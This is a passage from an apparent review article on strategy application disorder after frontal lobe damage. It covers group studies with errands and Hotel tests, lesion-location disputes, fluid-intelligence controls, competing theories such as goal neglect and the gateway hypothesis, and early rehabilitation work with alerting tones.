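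Because of the same selection, we can't estimate from these cases how common the pattern is. Shallice and Cipolotti point out that researchers choose patients for single-case studies because they are theoretically interesting, so striking dissociations will be more common in journals than on hospital wards. But a patient who passes every test in the clinic may go home with a clean report and never meet a researcher. The disorder could therefore be either more or less common among patients than it is in the literature.

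The three patients are also poor evidence about where damage has to be to cause these failures. A blow to the head can bruise the frontal lobes and also stretch and tear nerve fibres throughout the brain, and much of this wider damage does not show on an ordinary CT scan. Tranel and colleagues call it "somewhat hazardous" to localise lesions in severe head injuries, and complain that the 1991 paper described the three lesions only briefly. Burgess's group later published one CT slice for each of two of the patients in a review, but Tranel and colleagues thought the slices still did not show whether the ventromedial region was involved.

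AP is the only one whose lesion could be well localised, according to Shallice and Cipolotti. It was on both sides of the brain, in areas 10 and 11 on the standard numbered map of the cortex. They describe this location as frontopolar, meaning at the front tip of the brain. But Tranel and colleagues count the inner part of area 11 and the lower inner part of area 10 as ventromedial, so AP could support either theory of where the critical tissue is. The later cases don't narrow down the location, since GN's surgery was on the left and PF's was on the right.

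The dissociation still holds, because a patient can pass one kind of test and fail another whether or not anyone knows exactly which tissue is missing. Shallice and Cipolotti say that inferences about separable systems do not depend on precise anatomy. To answer the anatomical question, researchers needed more patients with better-defined lesions. Smith and colleagues, for example, recruited 34 people with strokes, tumours and other focal damage, and excluded anyone with a traumatic brain injury.

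## Does the pattern hold in larger groups of patients, and which brain damage produces it?

Groups of neurological patients generally do worse than healthy people on open-ended tasks. This is weak evidence for strategy application disorder, because brain damage lowers scores on most tests. The more useful studies also measured the patients' IQ or gave them structured tests, so we can check whether their open-ended scores are lower than their other scores would predict.

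### Errands in a shopping mall

Tranel and colleagues came closest to repeating the 1991 study in groups of patients. They tested nine people with ventromedial damage on both sides, eight with prefrontal damage elsewhere, 17 with damage outside the frontal areas, and 20 healthy people. Most of the patients had had a stroke or an operation to remove a benign tumour. The three patient groups had similar scores on tests of IQ, memory, card sorting and Trail Making, and no group's average was in the impaired range.

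The groups did differ on the 11 errands in the mall. The ventromedial patients made an average of 7.6 errors, the other prefrontal patients 5.9, the patients with damage elsewhere 4.5, and the healthy people 3.4. So a group of patients can score similarly to other patients on the standard tests and still do much worse at errands.

The result is less clear for individuals. Some patients in the study had impaired scores on particular standard tests that don't show in the group averages. Card sorting and Trail Making also accounted for roughly 20 to 35% of the variation in some open-ended scores. The two kinds of test overlap, and the 1991 patients with the clearest split between them were probably at one end of a range.

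On the Six Elements Test, which the patients did at a desk while an examiner watched through a one-way window, the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. The ventromedial patients attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks and the healthy people 4.9. The patients had clear trouble in the mall but only doubtful trouble in the laboratory, which makes it harder to dismiss the setting as a cause. But their lower average at the desk could still reflect a real difference, since nine patients are too few to rule one out. Tranel and colleagues suggest that Burgess's group may have found stronger effects because more of its patients had head injuries or malignant tumours. They don't think either test is worth the time it takes in a routine assessment.

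### Good plans and broken rules

An errands score does not show whether someone planned badly or failed to follow a good plan. In *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, Burgess, Veitch and colleagues (2000) used the separate scores of the Greenwich test to distinguish the two. They tested 60 people with well-defined brain lesions and 60 people of similar age and IQ without lesions.

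Rule breaks and missed switches were associated with damage to the inner surface and tip of the frontal lobes, in areas 8, 9 and especially 10. Poor plans were associated with damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe. If planning and following a plan depend on different tissue, a patient could lose one and keep much of the other. The 1991 study could not show this because it did not score the two stages separately.

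Damage much further back caused the broadest difficulties. People with lesions in the left posterior cingulate, a strip on the inner surface of the brain, or in the forceps major, a bundle of fibres joining the back parts of the two hemispheres, did badly on every score except planning, including those for learning the rules and recalling what they had done. So a patient can fail a multitasking test without any frontal damage.

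Burgess and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the scores to test whether a few underlying abilities could explain the correlations between them. They settled on three: memory for past events and instructions, memory for delayed intentions, and planning. The last two depend on the first, because people can't follow a rule they never learned. The researchers matched these abilities to brain regions only tentatively, and other models might fit the scores equally well.

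Gouveia, Brucki and colleagues also reported the split between planning and following a plan, in an abstract from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2007). Patients with left frontal damage had an adequate strategy for the modified Six Elements Test, but did badly because they were more likely to break its rules. They also did badly on verbal fluency and Trail Making, so they do not have strategy application disorder in Burgess's strict sense.

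Other patients follow the rules fairly well and leave the errands undone. Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, tried an easier errands test on the kinds of patient that clinicians routinely see. They identified 19 "rule breakers" and 26 "task failers":

| Group | Patients | Rule breaks | Rule breaks per patient | Task failures | Task failures per patient |
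|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breakers | 19 | 224 | 11.8 | 65 | 3.4 |
| Task failers | 26 | 78 | 3.0 | 171 | 6.6 |

The contrast in the table partly follows from sorting the patients by their errors. The two groups also had different symptoms in everyday life, which is better evidence because the sorting did not guarantee it. A total error score would hide the difference between the groups.

Patients break rules on short tests too, as they did in the doodling task. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* (2020) describes 53 patients with damage to one frontal lobe who took a letter fluency test, which typically excludes proper names. Patients with left frontal damage broke more rules. An examiner who counted only correct words would have missed this. On a test of fluid intelligence, the 53 patients did not differ reliably from healthy people, and only three scored below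 the 5th percentile.

### How much of this is lost fluid intelligence?

Frontal damage often lowers fluid intelligence, and almost every mental test draws on fluid intelligence to some extent. A patient might therefore fail a test of planning or switching without having lost any specific ability to plan or switch. Lower fluid intelligence could also explain why patients fail at errands.

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* by comparing patients with healthy people who had the same fluid intelligence. Suppose healthy people make two fewer card-sorting errors for every ten extra points of fluid intelligence. A patient who has lost 20 points should then make about four extra errors. If he does, the loss of fluid intelligence is enough to explain his score, but if he makes ten extra errors, he has some other problem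 as well.

They measured fluid intelligence with the Cattell Culture Fair, four timed sets of problems with geometric shapes, such as completing a series or finding the odd one out. In 44 people with frontal lesions, lower fluid intelligence fully explained the poor card sorting. The location of the damage within the frontal lobes made no difference. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, list verbal fluency and Part B of the Trail Making Test as other standard tests on which fluid intelligence explains the frontal deficit.

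On the Hotel test, however, the patients divided their time worse than their fluid intelligence would predict. Twenty-one of the frontal patients took it, along with 25 healthy people. The patients also did worse than predicted at explaining proverbs and at recognising when someone in a story has made a social blunder. According to Smith and colleagues, several of whom also belong to Roca's group, later studies of Parkinson's disease, frontotemporal dementia and schizophrenia found the same contrast between the Hotel test and the standard tests.

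Smith and colleagues then repeated the Hotel test with 32 patients and 30 healthy people. Their version lasted nine minutes and had three sorting jobs, so an even split was three minutes on each. The patients deviated from an even split by an average of 335 seconds and the healthy people by 158. The patients' scores varied far more, which suggests some divided their time normally and others hardly switched.

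The patients averaged 96 on the Culture Fair and the healthy people 107. As a rough estimate from the published averages and correlations, each point of IQ went with about 4 fewer seconds of deviation, so the 11-point gap explains a little over 40 of the 177 seconds that separated the groups. The remaining difference of about 135 seconds is still statistically significant.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two tests. A single test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for its score will remove too little of its effect, and this could account for some of the 135 seconds. But adjusting for the same intelligence test removed the whole card-sorting deficit in Roca's patients.

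Alderman and colleagues did a similar check on the errands test. After they adjusted for IQ on the Wechsler scales, patients still did worse than healthy people. This is a weaker control than the Culture Fair, because the Wechsler scales partly measure knowledge from before the injury.

The claim about the standard tests has weaker support than the claim about the Hotel test. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018), 39 frontal patients did worse than healthy people on verbal fluency and the Stroop test, and both deficits remained after adjusting for fluid intelligence. The patients were 1.30 standard deviations below the healthy group on fluency but only 0.46 below on fluid intelligence, so even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated, the drop in fluid intelligence could explain at most 0.46 of the 1.30.

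So at least one standard test, fluency, seems to measure abilities beyond fluid intelligence. These may include language, since patients with left frontal damage did worse on the fluency test than those with right frontal damage. The finding about open-ended tasks does not depend on this. Several studies agree that patients who divide their time badly on the Hotel test do worse than their fluid intelligence explains.

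Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain support fluid intelligence. John Duncan, who worked on both Roca's and Smith's studies, links it to the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Smith's patients with more damage to this network tended to have lower Culture Fair scores (a correlation of −.53). In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues instead link fluid intelligence to the right frontal lobe and find that the extent of damage to the network does not predict it. The Hotel result holds either way, because the adjustment uses the patient's test score and not the brain scan.

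### Where is the damage?

The group studies do not agree on a location:

| Study | Patients | Open-ended task | Damage associated with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess and colleagues | 60, with lesions in various regions | Greenwich test | Areas 8, 9 and 10, mainly left, for rule breaks; right dorsolateral for planning |
| Tranel and colleagues | 34, of whom 17 had prefrontal lesions | Multiple Errands Test | Ventromedial, both sides |
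| Gouveia and colleagues | Left or right frontal lesions | Modified Six Elements Test | Left frontal |
| Roca and colleagues | 21, all with frontal lesions | Hotel test | Right anterior frontal |
| Smith and colleagues | 32, with lesions in various regions | Short Hotel test | No consistent location |

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the patients. Of Roca's 21 patients who took the Hotel test, eight had mainly right lateral damage and five mainly left. Researchers looking for damage shared by the worst performers are more likely to find it in areas where more patients have lesions. Burgess's group mostly tested people with tumours, many of them gliomas. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, so they can affect the brain beyond their visible edge.

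An earlier, often-cited study by Levine and colleagues (1998) does little to show which brain damage produces the pattern. It used a modified Six Elements Test to study focal lesions, head injury and normal ageing. But only ten of the patients had focal frontal lesions, and Tranel and colleagues point out that the study located lesions mostly from clinical CT scans taken soon after the injury, which can miss tissue that later dies.

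Tranel's evidence for the ventromedial region is weaker than the order of the averages suggests. The ventromedial patients made reliably more errors in the mall than healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal areas, but not reliably more than the other prefrontal patients. Those other prefrontal patients also completed fewer errands without error than healthy people did. The study is good evidence that prefrontal damage matters, but it cannot show that ventromedial damage matters more than other prefrontal damage.

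Area 10, at the front tip of the brain, has the most support from separate studies. Burgess and colleagues linked it specifically to rule breaks, and Roca and colleagues connected it with Hotel performance again in 2011. It was also damaged in AP, the 1991 patient with the best-localised lesion. But area 10 is large, so two research groups can both name it and mean different tissue. Its lower inner part belongs to Tranel's ventromedial region, yet Tranel and colleagues say that Burgess's finding lies outside that region.

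Very few people have damage to the tip of the frontal lobes alone. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes one such patient, first reported by Hoffmann and Bar-On, who performed normally on card sorting, the Tower of London, Trail Making and several other tests. This fits the first half of the pattern, in which patients pass short tests. To get enough patients for a group, researchers have to include people whose damage extends into neighbouring areas, which makes it hard to tell which area is responsible.

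Dreher, Koechlin and colleagues (2008), in *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking*, tried to address this problem by testing whether people with more damage to area 10, at the tip of the frontal lobe, make more errors. They compared seven people whose damage included this area, five with frontal damage elsewhere, and seven healthy people. Letters from the word "tablet" appeared one at a time on a screen. In the hardest condition, people had to judge whether each capital letter came immediately after the previous capital in the spelling of the word. Sometimes a run of lower-case letters, with a similar task of its own, came between the two capitals.

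Among the six patients with damage to left area 10, the amount of damage there correlated at .94 with errors in this condition. Errors did not correlate significantly with damage to any other area or with the total amount of damage. In an easier condition, where people switched between tasks but did not have to hold one in mind while doing the other, the correlation with area 10 damage was .65 and not significant. Dreher and colleagues conclude that the tip of the brain is necessary for keeping a main goal in mind while working on another.

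Six patients are too few to support a conclusion that specific, because correlations of .94 and .65 in a group that small could easily reflect the same underlying relationship. As a group, the patients with damage to the tip made more errors than healthy people, but the extra errors were not confined to the hardest condition. The experiment also probably doesn't resemble errands, because each letter's case told people which task to do, so they never had to decide for themselves when to switch.

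### The case against a single location

Smith and colleagues propose that there may be no critical lesion location. A task like the Hotel test combines many mental processes, and damage to any of them can disturb the rest. Such tasks would then be sensitive to brain damage because they depend on so many processes. If so, patients who fail one realistic task would not necessarily fail another, and their lesions should be scattered.

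Smith and colleagues' results fit both predictions. Hotel deviation correlated at only .23 with damage to the multiple-demand network and −.06 with damage to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people imagine scenes or let their minds wander. After an adjustment for IQ, the six patients who did worst across the realistic tasks had lesions on the left or the right, in frontal, parietal or more posterior regions. The comparable patients in Roca's study all had damage near the front. Among Smith's patients with purely frontal lesions, the four who did worst had damage in different parts of the frontal lobe.

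This seriously challenges the location Roca proposed, especially because two of the same researchers led or supervised both studies and used much the same methods. But Smith's study had only 14 patients with purely frontal damage, and the four who did worst are too few to establish that the damage is scattered. It also included nobody with a head injury, unlike the 1991 study.

The network measurements may also miss the effect of a small region, because they add up the volume of damage across a whole network. Suppose a small patch near the tip of the brain is critical. A patient with a tiny lesion there would have a low total and a bad Hotel score, while a patient with a large lesion elsewhere in the network would have a high total and a normal Hotel score. The correlation between total damage and Hotel score could then be close to zero. Smith's result is evidence against the idea that more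 damage to either network reliably makes people worse, but it doesn't rule out a small critical region.

Smith and colleagues also infer that realistic tasks share no common process, because scores on their three tasks mostly did not correlate. But only one of the three, the Hotel test, is open-ended. In Situations, people read 12 short stories about everyday life and chose between three answers to each question. In Switch Time, they answered questions about pictures or words, and a cue told them which to do. Both tests are structured, since the computer supplied one question at a time, so a patient who cannot organise his own time might do well on them.

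The nonsignificant correlations are also weak evidence against a link. Among the 32 patients, Hotel deviation correlated at .31 with slowness on Situations. That is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.04 to .59, so a moderate link remains possible. A fairer test of the shared process would give the same patients the Hotel test and an errands test, and count rule breaks in both. Smith's Hotel test did not score rule breaks, the errors that Burgess and colleagues associated with area 10.

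Smith and colleagues designed Switch Time to test whether patients get absorbed in a task and find it hard to leave. The cue to switch was deliberately subtle, a square with slightly rounded corners on one side. Healthy people were no slower to switch after 12 trials of the same task than after four, but patients were about two thirds of a second slower. Fluid intelligence did not explain the difference. Again, the patients who had the most trouble had scattered lesions.

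Damage near the front and inner surface of the prefrontal cortex probably makes these failures more likely, but they can occur without it. The Greenwich study found severe multitasking problems after damage at the back of the brain. A clinician therefore cannot infer frontal damage, let alone damage to area 10, from a failed Hotel test.

### Why larger samples have not settled it

Newer studies have far more patients, but they mostly lack the right lesions or the right tests. *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke* (2025) maps the brain damage of 522 young adults. Strokes most often affected the territory of the right middle cerebral artery, which mainly supplies the outer side of the brain. Much of the inner frontal surface gets its blood from the anterior cerebral artery, and damage in that artery's territory was too rare to include in the analysis.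 The study therefore provides almost no evidence on the tissue that Burgess and Tranel disagree about.

Tumours reach the front of the brain more often, but low-grade gliomas grow slowly, so other tissue may take over some of the damaged area's functions, as Penfield first supposed had happened in his sister. *Presurgical Executive Functioning in Low-Grade Glioma Patients Cannot Be Topographically Mapped* (2023) combined patients from Tilburg and Paris and looked for any point in the brain where a tumour was associated with poor scores on standard executive tests. No point passed the statistical threshold, with or without adjusting for tumour size. The patients took only standard tests, so we don't know whether an open-ended task would have produced a clearer map.

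The answer can also depend on how researchers analyse the scans. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023), a guide to these methods, describes a study that analysed executive problems after stroke in three ways. When the researchers looked at each point of damaged tissue separately, they linked the problems to the left temporal and parietal lobes. When they looked at the fibre bundles that the strokes had cut, they linked the problems to a wide range of connections in the left hemisphere, including some that run to the frontal lobes. An analysis of whole networks added several left frontal regions that had lost their connections. A patient's frontal lobe can therefore look intact on a scan but have lost some of its function because the fibres connecting it to the rest of the brain are damaged.

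## Why do patients who know the rules fail to follow them?

The 1991 patients had the rules on a card in front of them and still spent too long on one task. Psychologists have blamed failures like this on a weak system for overriding routine, a failure to turn instructions into goals, trouble shifting attention between the outside world and one's own thoughts, or the number of things a complicated task requires.

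### Routine action and the supervisory system

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) begins with how much people do without thinking. A practised driver can brake, signal and change gear while talking. Norman and Shallice proposed that each well-learned action has a schema, a stored program for carrying it out, and that starting a large schema such as driving readies the smaller ones within it.

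Schemas compete for control. Each has a level of activation, which rises when its triggering conditions appear (brake lights ahead, for braking) and falls when an incompatible schema is active. A schema takes control once its level passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling. It needs no attention, and it usually produces the right action because the right action is usually the habitual one. When it isn't, people make slips, like the man who went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening clothes.

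A slower supervisory system can intervene by adding activation to one schema or taking it away from another, which changes which one wins. It cannot choose an action directly. People need this system for planning, correcting errors, handling new or dangerous tasks, and resisting a habit or temptation. Its influence lasts only while the person keeps attending. One of the two authors had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but took one when his attention lapsed for a moment.

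Norman and Shallice thought that prefrontal damage could weaken the supervisory system and leave contention scheduling to control behaviour alone. The patient should then get stuck on one schema if it is much stronger than the rest, and be easily distracted if several are about equally strong. Clinicians see both problems in frontal patients, and the theory can explain them with a single fault. Shallice and Cipolotti describe utilisation behaviour, an extreme form of distractibility in which a patient might start dealing from a nearby pack of cards after being told to do something else.

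Cooper and Shallice later turned the competition between schemas into a working computer model in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*. The supervisory system is specified much less precisely, and as an explanation of strategy application disorder it predicts failures that some patients don't have. Norman and Shallice support their theory with frontal patients' poor scores on naming ink colours, which requires resisting the habit of reading, and on card sorting, which requires correcting errors. But two of the three 1991 patients did well on the standard frontal tests and still could not organise six simple tasks. If they had lost the whole supervisory system, they should have failed the standard tests too.

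### Intentions that do not come back

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess proposed a narrower fault, that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it after a delay unless something in the situation signalled it directly. On their account, people normally mark an intention to do something later so that it can interrupt routine activity when the time comes, but in the patients this marking fails or has no effect.

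A patient taking the Six Elements Test plans to do sums for two and a half minutes and then name pictures, but she keeps doing sums past that time. When she begins the sums, the arithmetic schema takes control, and each new sum she sees triggers it again. According to Norman and Shallice, a schema in control keeps running until it reaches its goal, it lacks something it needs, or something switches it off. She has more sums than she can finish and everything she needs to do them, so the schema will stop only if something switches it off.

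After two and a half minutes, nothing on the desk changes to prompt a switch from arithmetic to picture naming, since the pictures have been in view all along. In a healthy person, the marked intention comes to mind at about this point, and the supervisory system adds activation to picture naming and suppresses arithmetic. In the patient, the intention stays dormant and she goes on to the next sum. If the examiner stopped her to ask for the rule, she could probably give it, because the question would be a cue. In card sorting, patients get a cue after every mistake, when the examiner says "wrong".

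A later experiment comes close to testing this fault alone. Shallice and Cipolotti describe a 2011 study by Volle and colleagues, in which 45 people with focal brain damage had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task. They had a stopwatch. The eight with damage to area 10 pressed every 48 seconds on average, and the others every 32. The area 10 patients were not impaired on control tasks that did not involve time.

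Pressing a key is about as simple as an intention can be, so the plan's complexity can hardly explain why these patients failed. They may have had a poor sense of time, though. Someone who feels that 30 seconds have passed when it has been 48 will check the stopwatch too late, even if they remember the intention on schedule. Patients who could judge 30 seconds accurately with nothing else to do, but still pressed late during another task, would be better evidence for lost intentions.

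If delayed intentions can fail while other supervisory functions still work, the supervisory system must have separate parts. Shallice and Burgess (1996), in *The domain of supervisory processes and temporal organization of behaviour*, argue that the system is divided in this way, partly because patients' scores on different tests of it correlate only weakly.

Reaction times support them. When the wait before a signal varies between three and seven seconds, healthy people respond 30 to 40 milliseconds faster after a long wait, because the signal becomes more likely the longer they wait. Shallice and Cipolotti report that patients with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe were slower after a long wait, but performed normally when the wait was always the same length. They seem not to have registered that the signal was becoming more likely. Patients with damage to the upper middle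 part of the frontal lobes were slow on every reaction-time task, averaging 821 milliseconds on one of them, compared with 607 for healthy people.

Dividing the supervisory system into parts makes the theory compatible with the 1991 results, but also harder to refute, because a theorist who can add a new part whenever a patient passes one test and fails another can explain any pattern of scores. The reactivation account is easier to refute, because it predicts that the same patients will do much better when a cue in the scene prompts them to switch.

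### Goal neglect

Some patients state a rule aloud while breaking it. Duncan and Baddeley retell two examples in *The central executive component of working memory*. Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say that he must raise his hand, but fail to move it. Baddeley described a patient who had scissors and string and had been told not to cut the string yet. He started cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he agreed that he shouldn't be cutting but carried on.

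Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call it goal neglect when someone understands and remembers a requirement but fails to act on it. They propose that a frontal process has to activate each requirement in the instructions before that requirement can guide behaviour. They think this process is also fundamental to general intelligence. If so, healthy people with low fluid intelligence should also show goal neglect.

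Their letter-monitoring task tests this. Pairs of letters or numbers appear side by side on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. A message at the start specifies which side to watch, and the person reads aloud the letters on that side and ignores the numbers. After the tenth of 13 pairs, a plus or minus sign appears in the middle. A plus means the person should watch the right side for the remaining pairs, and a minus means the left.

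In Duncan and Baddeley's early report on the task, 15 of 90 healthy adults ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started. All 90 could state the rule afterwards, and sheets of paper reading PLUS and MINUS had been on the correct sides of the table the whole time. The switch wasn't too hard for them either, since seven of the 15 soon began to follow the rule after the experimenter asked about it. In a second group, aged 60 to 70, everyone eventually followed the rule once the experimenter started pointing out mistakes.

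As predicted, people with low fluid intelligence were more likely to ignore the sign. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on the Culture Fair test ignored it, and no one who scored more than one standard deviation above average did, though few people were at either extreme. In the older group, ignoring the sign correlated at .54 with Culture Fair errors but at only .05 with a vocabulary test. Five of seven people with frontal head injuries also ignored the sign, a much higher proportion than among the healthy adults.

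The total length of the instructions seems to matter more than how hard the task is at any one moment. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each. In 28% of cases, people responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials for a rule, but in about two thirds of those cases they could still state the rule at the end. Scores correlated at .57 with the Culture Fair, a test of fluid intelligence, and excluding the rules that people had misremembered made no difference. An imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, compared runs that used two rules with runs that used four. Only one rule applied at a time in both, but people missed more targets when there were four.

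Duncan, Emslie and colleagues found that goal neglect occurs when a task is new, has several requirements at once and gives little feedback about errors. The Six Elements Test has all of these features, so it seems especially likely to produce goal neglect.

Goal neglect also raises doubts about how much intelligence the high-scoring patients had kept. Duncan, Baddeley and Burgess tested three frontal patients with Wechsler IQs of 126 to 130. Their Culture Fair scores were 30 points lower on average. Selection explains part of this gap, because healthy people chosen for a very high score on one test also tend to score lower on another. If the two tests correlated at .7, healthy people with a Wechsler IQ of 128 would average about 120 on the Culture Fair. The injury may account for the remaining difference of more than 20 points.

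But a drop of 30 points would only bring them to about the population average, and people of average fluid intelligence can organise a shopping trip. So losing fluid intelligence does not fully explain why patients like these have such trouble in everyday life.

The Hotel results are a bigger problem. If dividing time badly were a form of goal neglect, and goal neglect came from low fluid intelligence, patients should do no worse than healthy people with the same Culture Fair score. The group studies found this for card sorting but not for the Hotel test.

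The timing of the errors may differ too. In the letter task, people who had followed the sign correctly very rarely went back to ignoring it, so goal neglect is mostly a failure to start acting on a requirement. In the Six Elements Test, someone who has switched on time once still has to remember to switch four more times.

"Goal neglect" could still accurately describe what the patients do, whatever its link to intelligence, but it would only name the gap between knowing a rule and following it. We would need to explain separately why the goal did not become active.

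### The gateway hypothesis

Someone doing sums has to turn their attention from the page to a thought to realise that it is time to stop. In *Function and localization within rostral prefrontal cortex (area 10)* (2007), Burgess and his colleagues propose that area 10 helps people attend either to their surroundings or to thoughts they produce or maintain themselves, such as an intention. On this gateway hypothesis, the inner (medial) part supports the first kind of attention and the outer (lateral) part supports the second. If the gateway kept a patient's attention on the surroundings, the patient would keep working on whatever was in view.

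Most of the support comes from brain imaging in healthy people. The review *The Structural and Functional Organization of Cognition* reports that lateral area 10 becomes more active when people keep an intention in mind, while activity in the upper medial part stays the same or falls. Barban, Carlesimo and colleagues (2013), in *Functional Brain Activity within the Medial and Lateral Portion of BA10*, varied how noticeable the stimuli were and how much people had to remember. Noticeability affected medial area 10, and memory load affected left lateral area 10, though the effect of memory load depended on whether people also had an intention to carry out.

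*The Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation by Implementation Intentions* describes an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues that is closer to the patients' problem. Some instructions told people to press the middle button if the same letter appeared on both sides. Others said only that they could score five points if it did, leaving them to act on this themselves. People did better when the instruction specified the action. Medial area 10 was more active with these instructions, and lateral area 10 was more active when people had to take the initiative.

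Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Prefrontal cortical activation associated with prospective memory*, people walked around a real street with intentions to carry out. Medial area 10 was more active when they carried out these intentions than in a condition where they did not, but compared with a baseline, the increase was significant only for social intentions.

These studies show which areas are active when healthy people act on an intention, but they cannot show that people would fail without those areas. Shallice and Cipolotti also stress this limit of imaging. The gateway hypothesis also barely competes with the reactivation account, because both could describe the same event. The reactivation account treats it as a failure of memory, in which the intention doesn't come back, while the gateway hypothesis treats it as a failure of attention, in which the gateway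 doesn't open.

The hypothesis makes one prediction of its own, that damage to different parts of area 10 should cause different errors. Someone with lateral damage should stay on the page of sums too long, while someone with medial damage should miss things around them, such as the shop they need to visit. Finding enough patients to test this would be hard because very few have damage confined to area 10, let alone to one part of it.

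### Many ways to fail

If Smith and colleagues are right that open-ended tasks are sensitive to brain damage only because they combine many processes, these patients may not have lost a separate ability to organise tasks.

Suppose the brain has 20 separate processes and each patient has lost one at random. The Hotel test needs ten of them, and card sorting needs four of those ten. Half of the patients will fail the Hotel test and a fifth will fail both tests, so 30% will pass card sorting but fail the Hotel test. These patients will look as if they have strategy application disorder, although none has lost an ability to organise tasks as such. Their lesions will be scattered, because the missing process differs between patients. If an errands test needs a partly different set of processes, some patients will fail one open-ended test and pass the other, and the correlation between the two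 will be weak.

Real processes also affect one another. Smith and colleagues point out that a weakened process can send late or inaccurate information to others, or compete with them for mental resources. A small loss could therefore do more damage in a task with many parts.

This explains the scattered lesions and weak correlations in their data more simply than a theory with one critical system does. It explains the errors less well. If there are many ways to fail, we would expect many kinds of mistake, such as switching too often or losing one's place in a pile of invoices. The 1991 sample was small, but its three patients typically made the same specific mistake, staying too long on one task.

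Volle's key-pressing result is also hard to explain by complexity, since the patients only had to remember one action. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with their own Switch Time test. Its demands are fairly simple, but patients were still unusually slow to leave a task after a long run of it.

Some patients divide their time better when they hear an occasional tone that carries no information about the task. Since a tone cannot replace a missing process, these patients probably still had the abilities needed to switch but were not using them at the right moment.

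Not every interruption seems to be enough. In Smith's Hotel test, an interruption came after every seven items. In one version, it was a yellow sheet that had to go on the same pile as the previous item. In the other, it was a written instruction to do something unrelated, such as point to a window. The two versions gave similar results, and the patients still divided their time badly. Smith's study had no version without interruptions, so we can't tell whether the patients would have done worse without them.

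### Which findings separate the explanations?

All of these explanations allow a patient to know a rule and still break it, so a patient's ability to recite the rules does not help us choose between them. Weak correlations between tests don't help much either, because they fit the complexity account, but Shallice and Burgess also expected them, since they held that the supervisory system has separate parts. Activity in area 10 fits the reactivation account and the gateway hypothesis equally well.

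The Hotel deficit that remains after adjusting for fluid intelligence counts against the version of goal neglect that ties it to intelligence, but it doesn't favour any one of the alternatives. The late key presses and the benefit from tones are the best evidence for the reactivation account. They suggest that at least some patients have trouble bringing an intention back to mind, even if others fail open-ended tasks for unrelated reasons. This conclusion is tentative because only eight patients with area 10 damage took the key-pressing test.

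A better experiment would vary the number of tasks and the presence of a cue separately. Patients could do six tasks with a voice announcing each switch, and on another day do two tasks with no announcements. They should do worse on the six tasks if complexity is the main problem, and worse on the two tasks without announcements if the problem is reactivating intentions. The comparison would not be perfect, because the voice also saves them from keeping track of the time.

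Existing data may hold some of the answer. Smith's examiners continuously recorded which Hotel job each person was doing, and the group has put its data online. Doing all three jobs requires at least two switches. If the problem is goal neglect, patients who make the first switch on time should usually make the second on time too. If they have to reactivate the intention for each switch, they could easily miss the second after making the first.

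## What helps patients keep to a plan?

Any prompt to stop and think, even one that contains no information, should help a patient who has kept an intention but fails to recall it at the right moment, but not one who has forgotten the task or never understood it. Whether such an aid helps a disorganised patient is therefore also evidence about what is wrong with them.

### A tone with no message

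In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), Tom Manly's group gave ten people with brain injuries the Hotel test with and without occasional tones. Without the tones, they did worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ, often staying on one job until they had too little time for the others. With the tones, they improved significantly, and on important measures they no longer differed significantly from the healthy group.

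According to *Goal Management Training for rehabilitation of executive functions* (Krasny-Pacini, Chevignard and Evans, 2014), the examiner told the patients only that the beeps might remind them to think about what they were doing and about their overall aims. The patients had no training in using the beeps. The beeps never came at the ideal moment to switch tasks, so patients could not get a perfect score just by switching at each one.

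To benefit from a tone, patients had to remember that there were five jobs, work out which ones they had neglected, and leave the current one. The tone carried no information about the jobs, so the patients must still have been able to do all of this. Manly's group therefore thinks the problem was more likely goal neglect than poor memory or comprehension.

Ten patients are too few to show that the tones made performance normal. Even compared with 100 healthy people, a group of ten would have to do about two thirds of a standard deviation worse for the difference to be significant, so the patients may still have performed worse than healthy people when they heard the tones. Their improvement over their own scores without tones is better evidence that the tones helped, because it doesn't depend on how similar the two groups were.

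Alerts did not help patients in a second experiment, a virtual-reality task by Sweeney's group that Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe. Patients walked around a storage unit choosing furniture to move. They also had to label fragile items, shut a particular door every time, and go to the front door every five minutes. The examiner introduced the alerts much as in the Hotel test. A general reminder to think about one's aims may be less useful when there are many small rules to recall, and limited evidence suggests that more severely impaired patients gain less from such prompts.

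### Does any interruption help?

A tone interrupts the current job, and after the examiner's hint it also reminds patients of their overall aim. In 2004, researchers in Aberdeen reported an experiment with interruptions but no such hint. People had ten minutes to divide between building with blocks, threading beads, folding paper and an alphabetical search. Twice, the examiner made them spend a minute on an unexpected fifth task.

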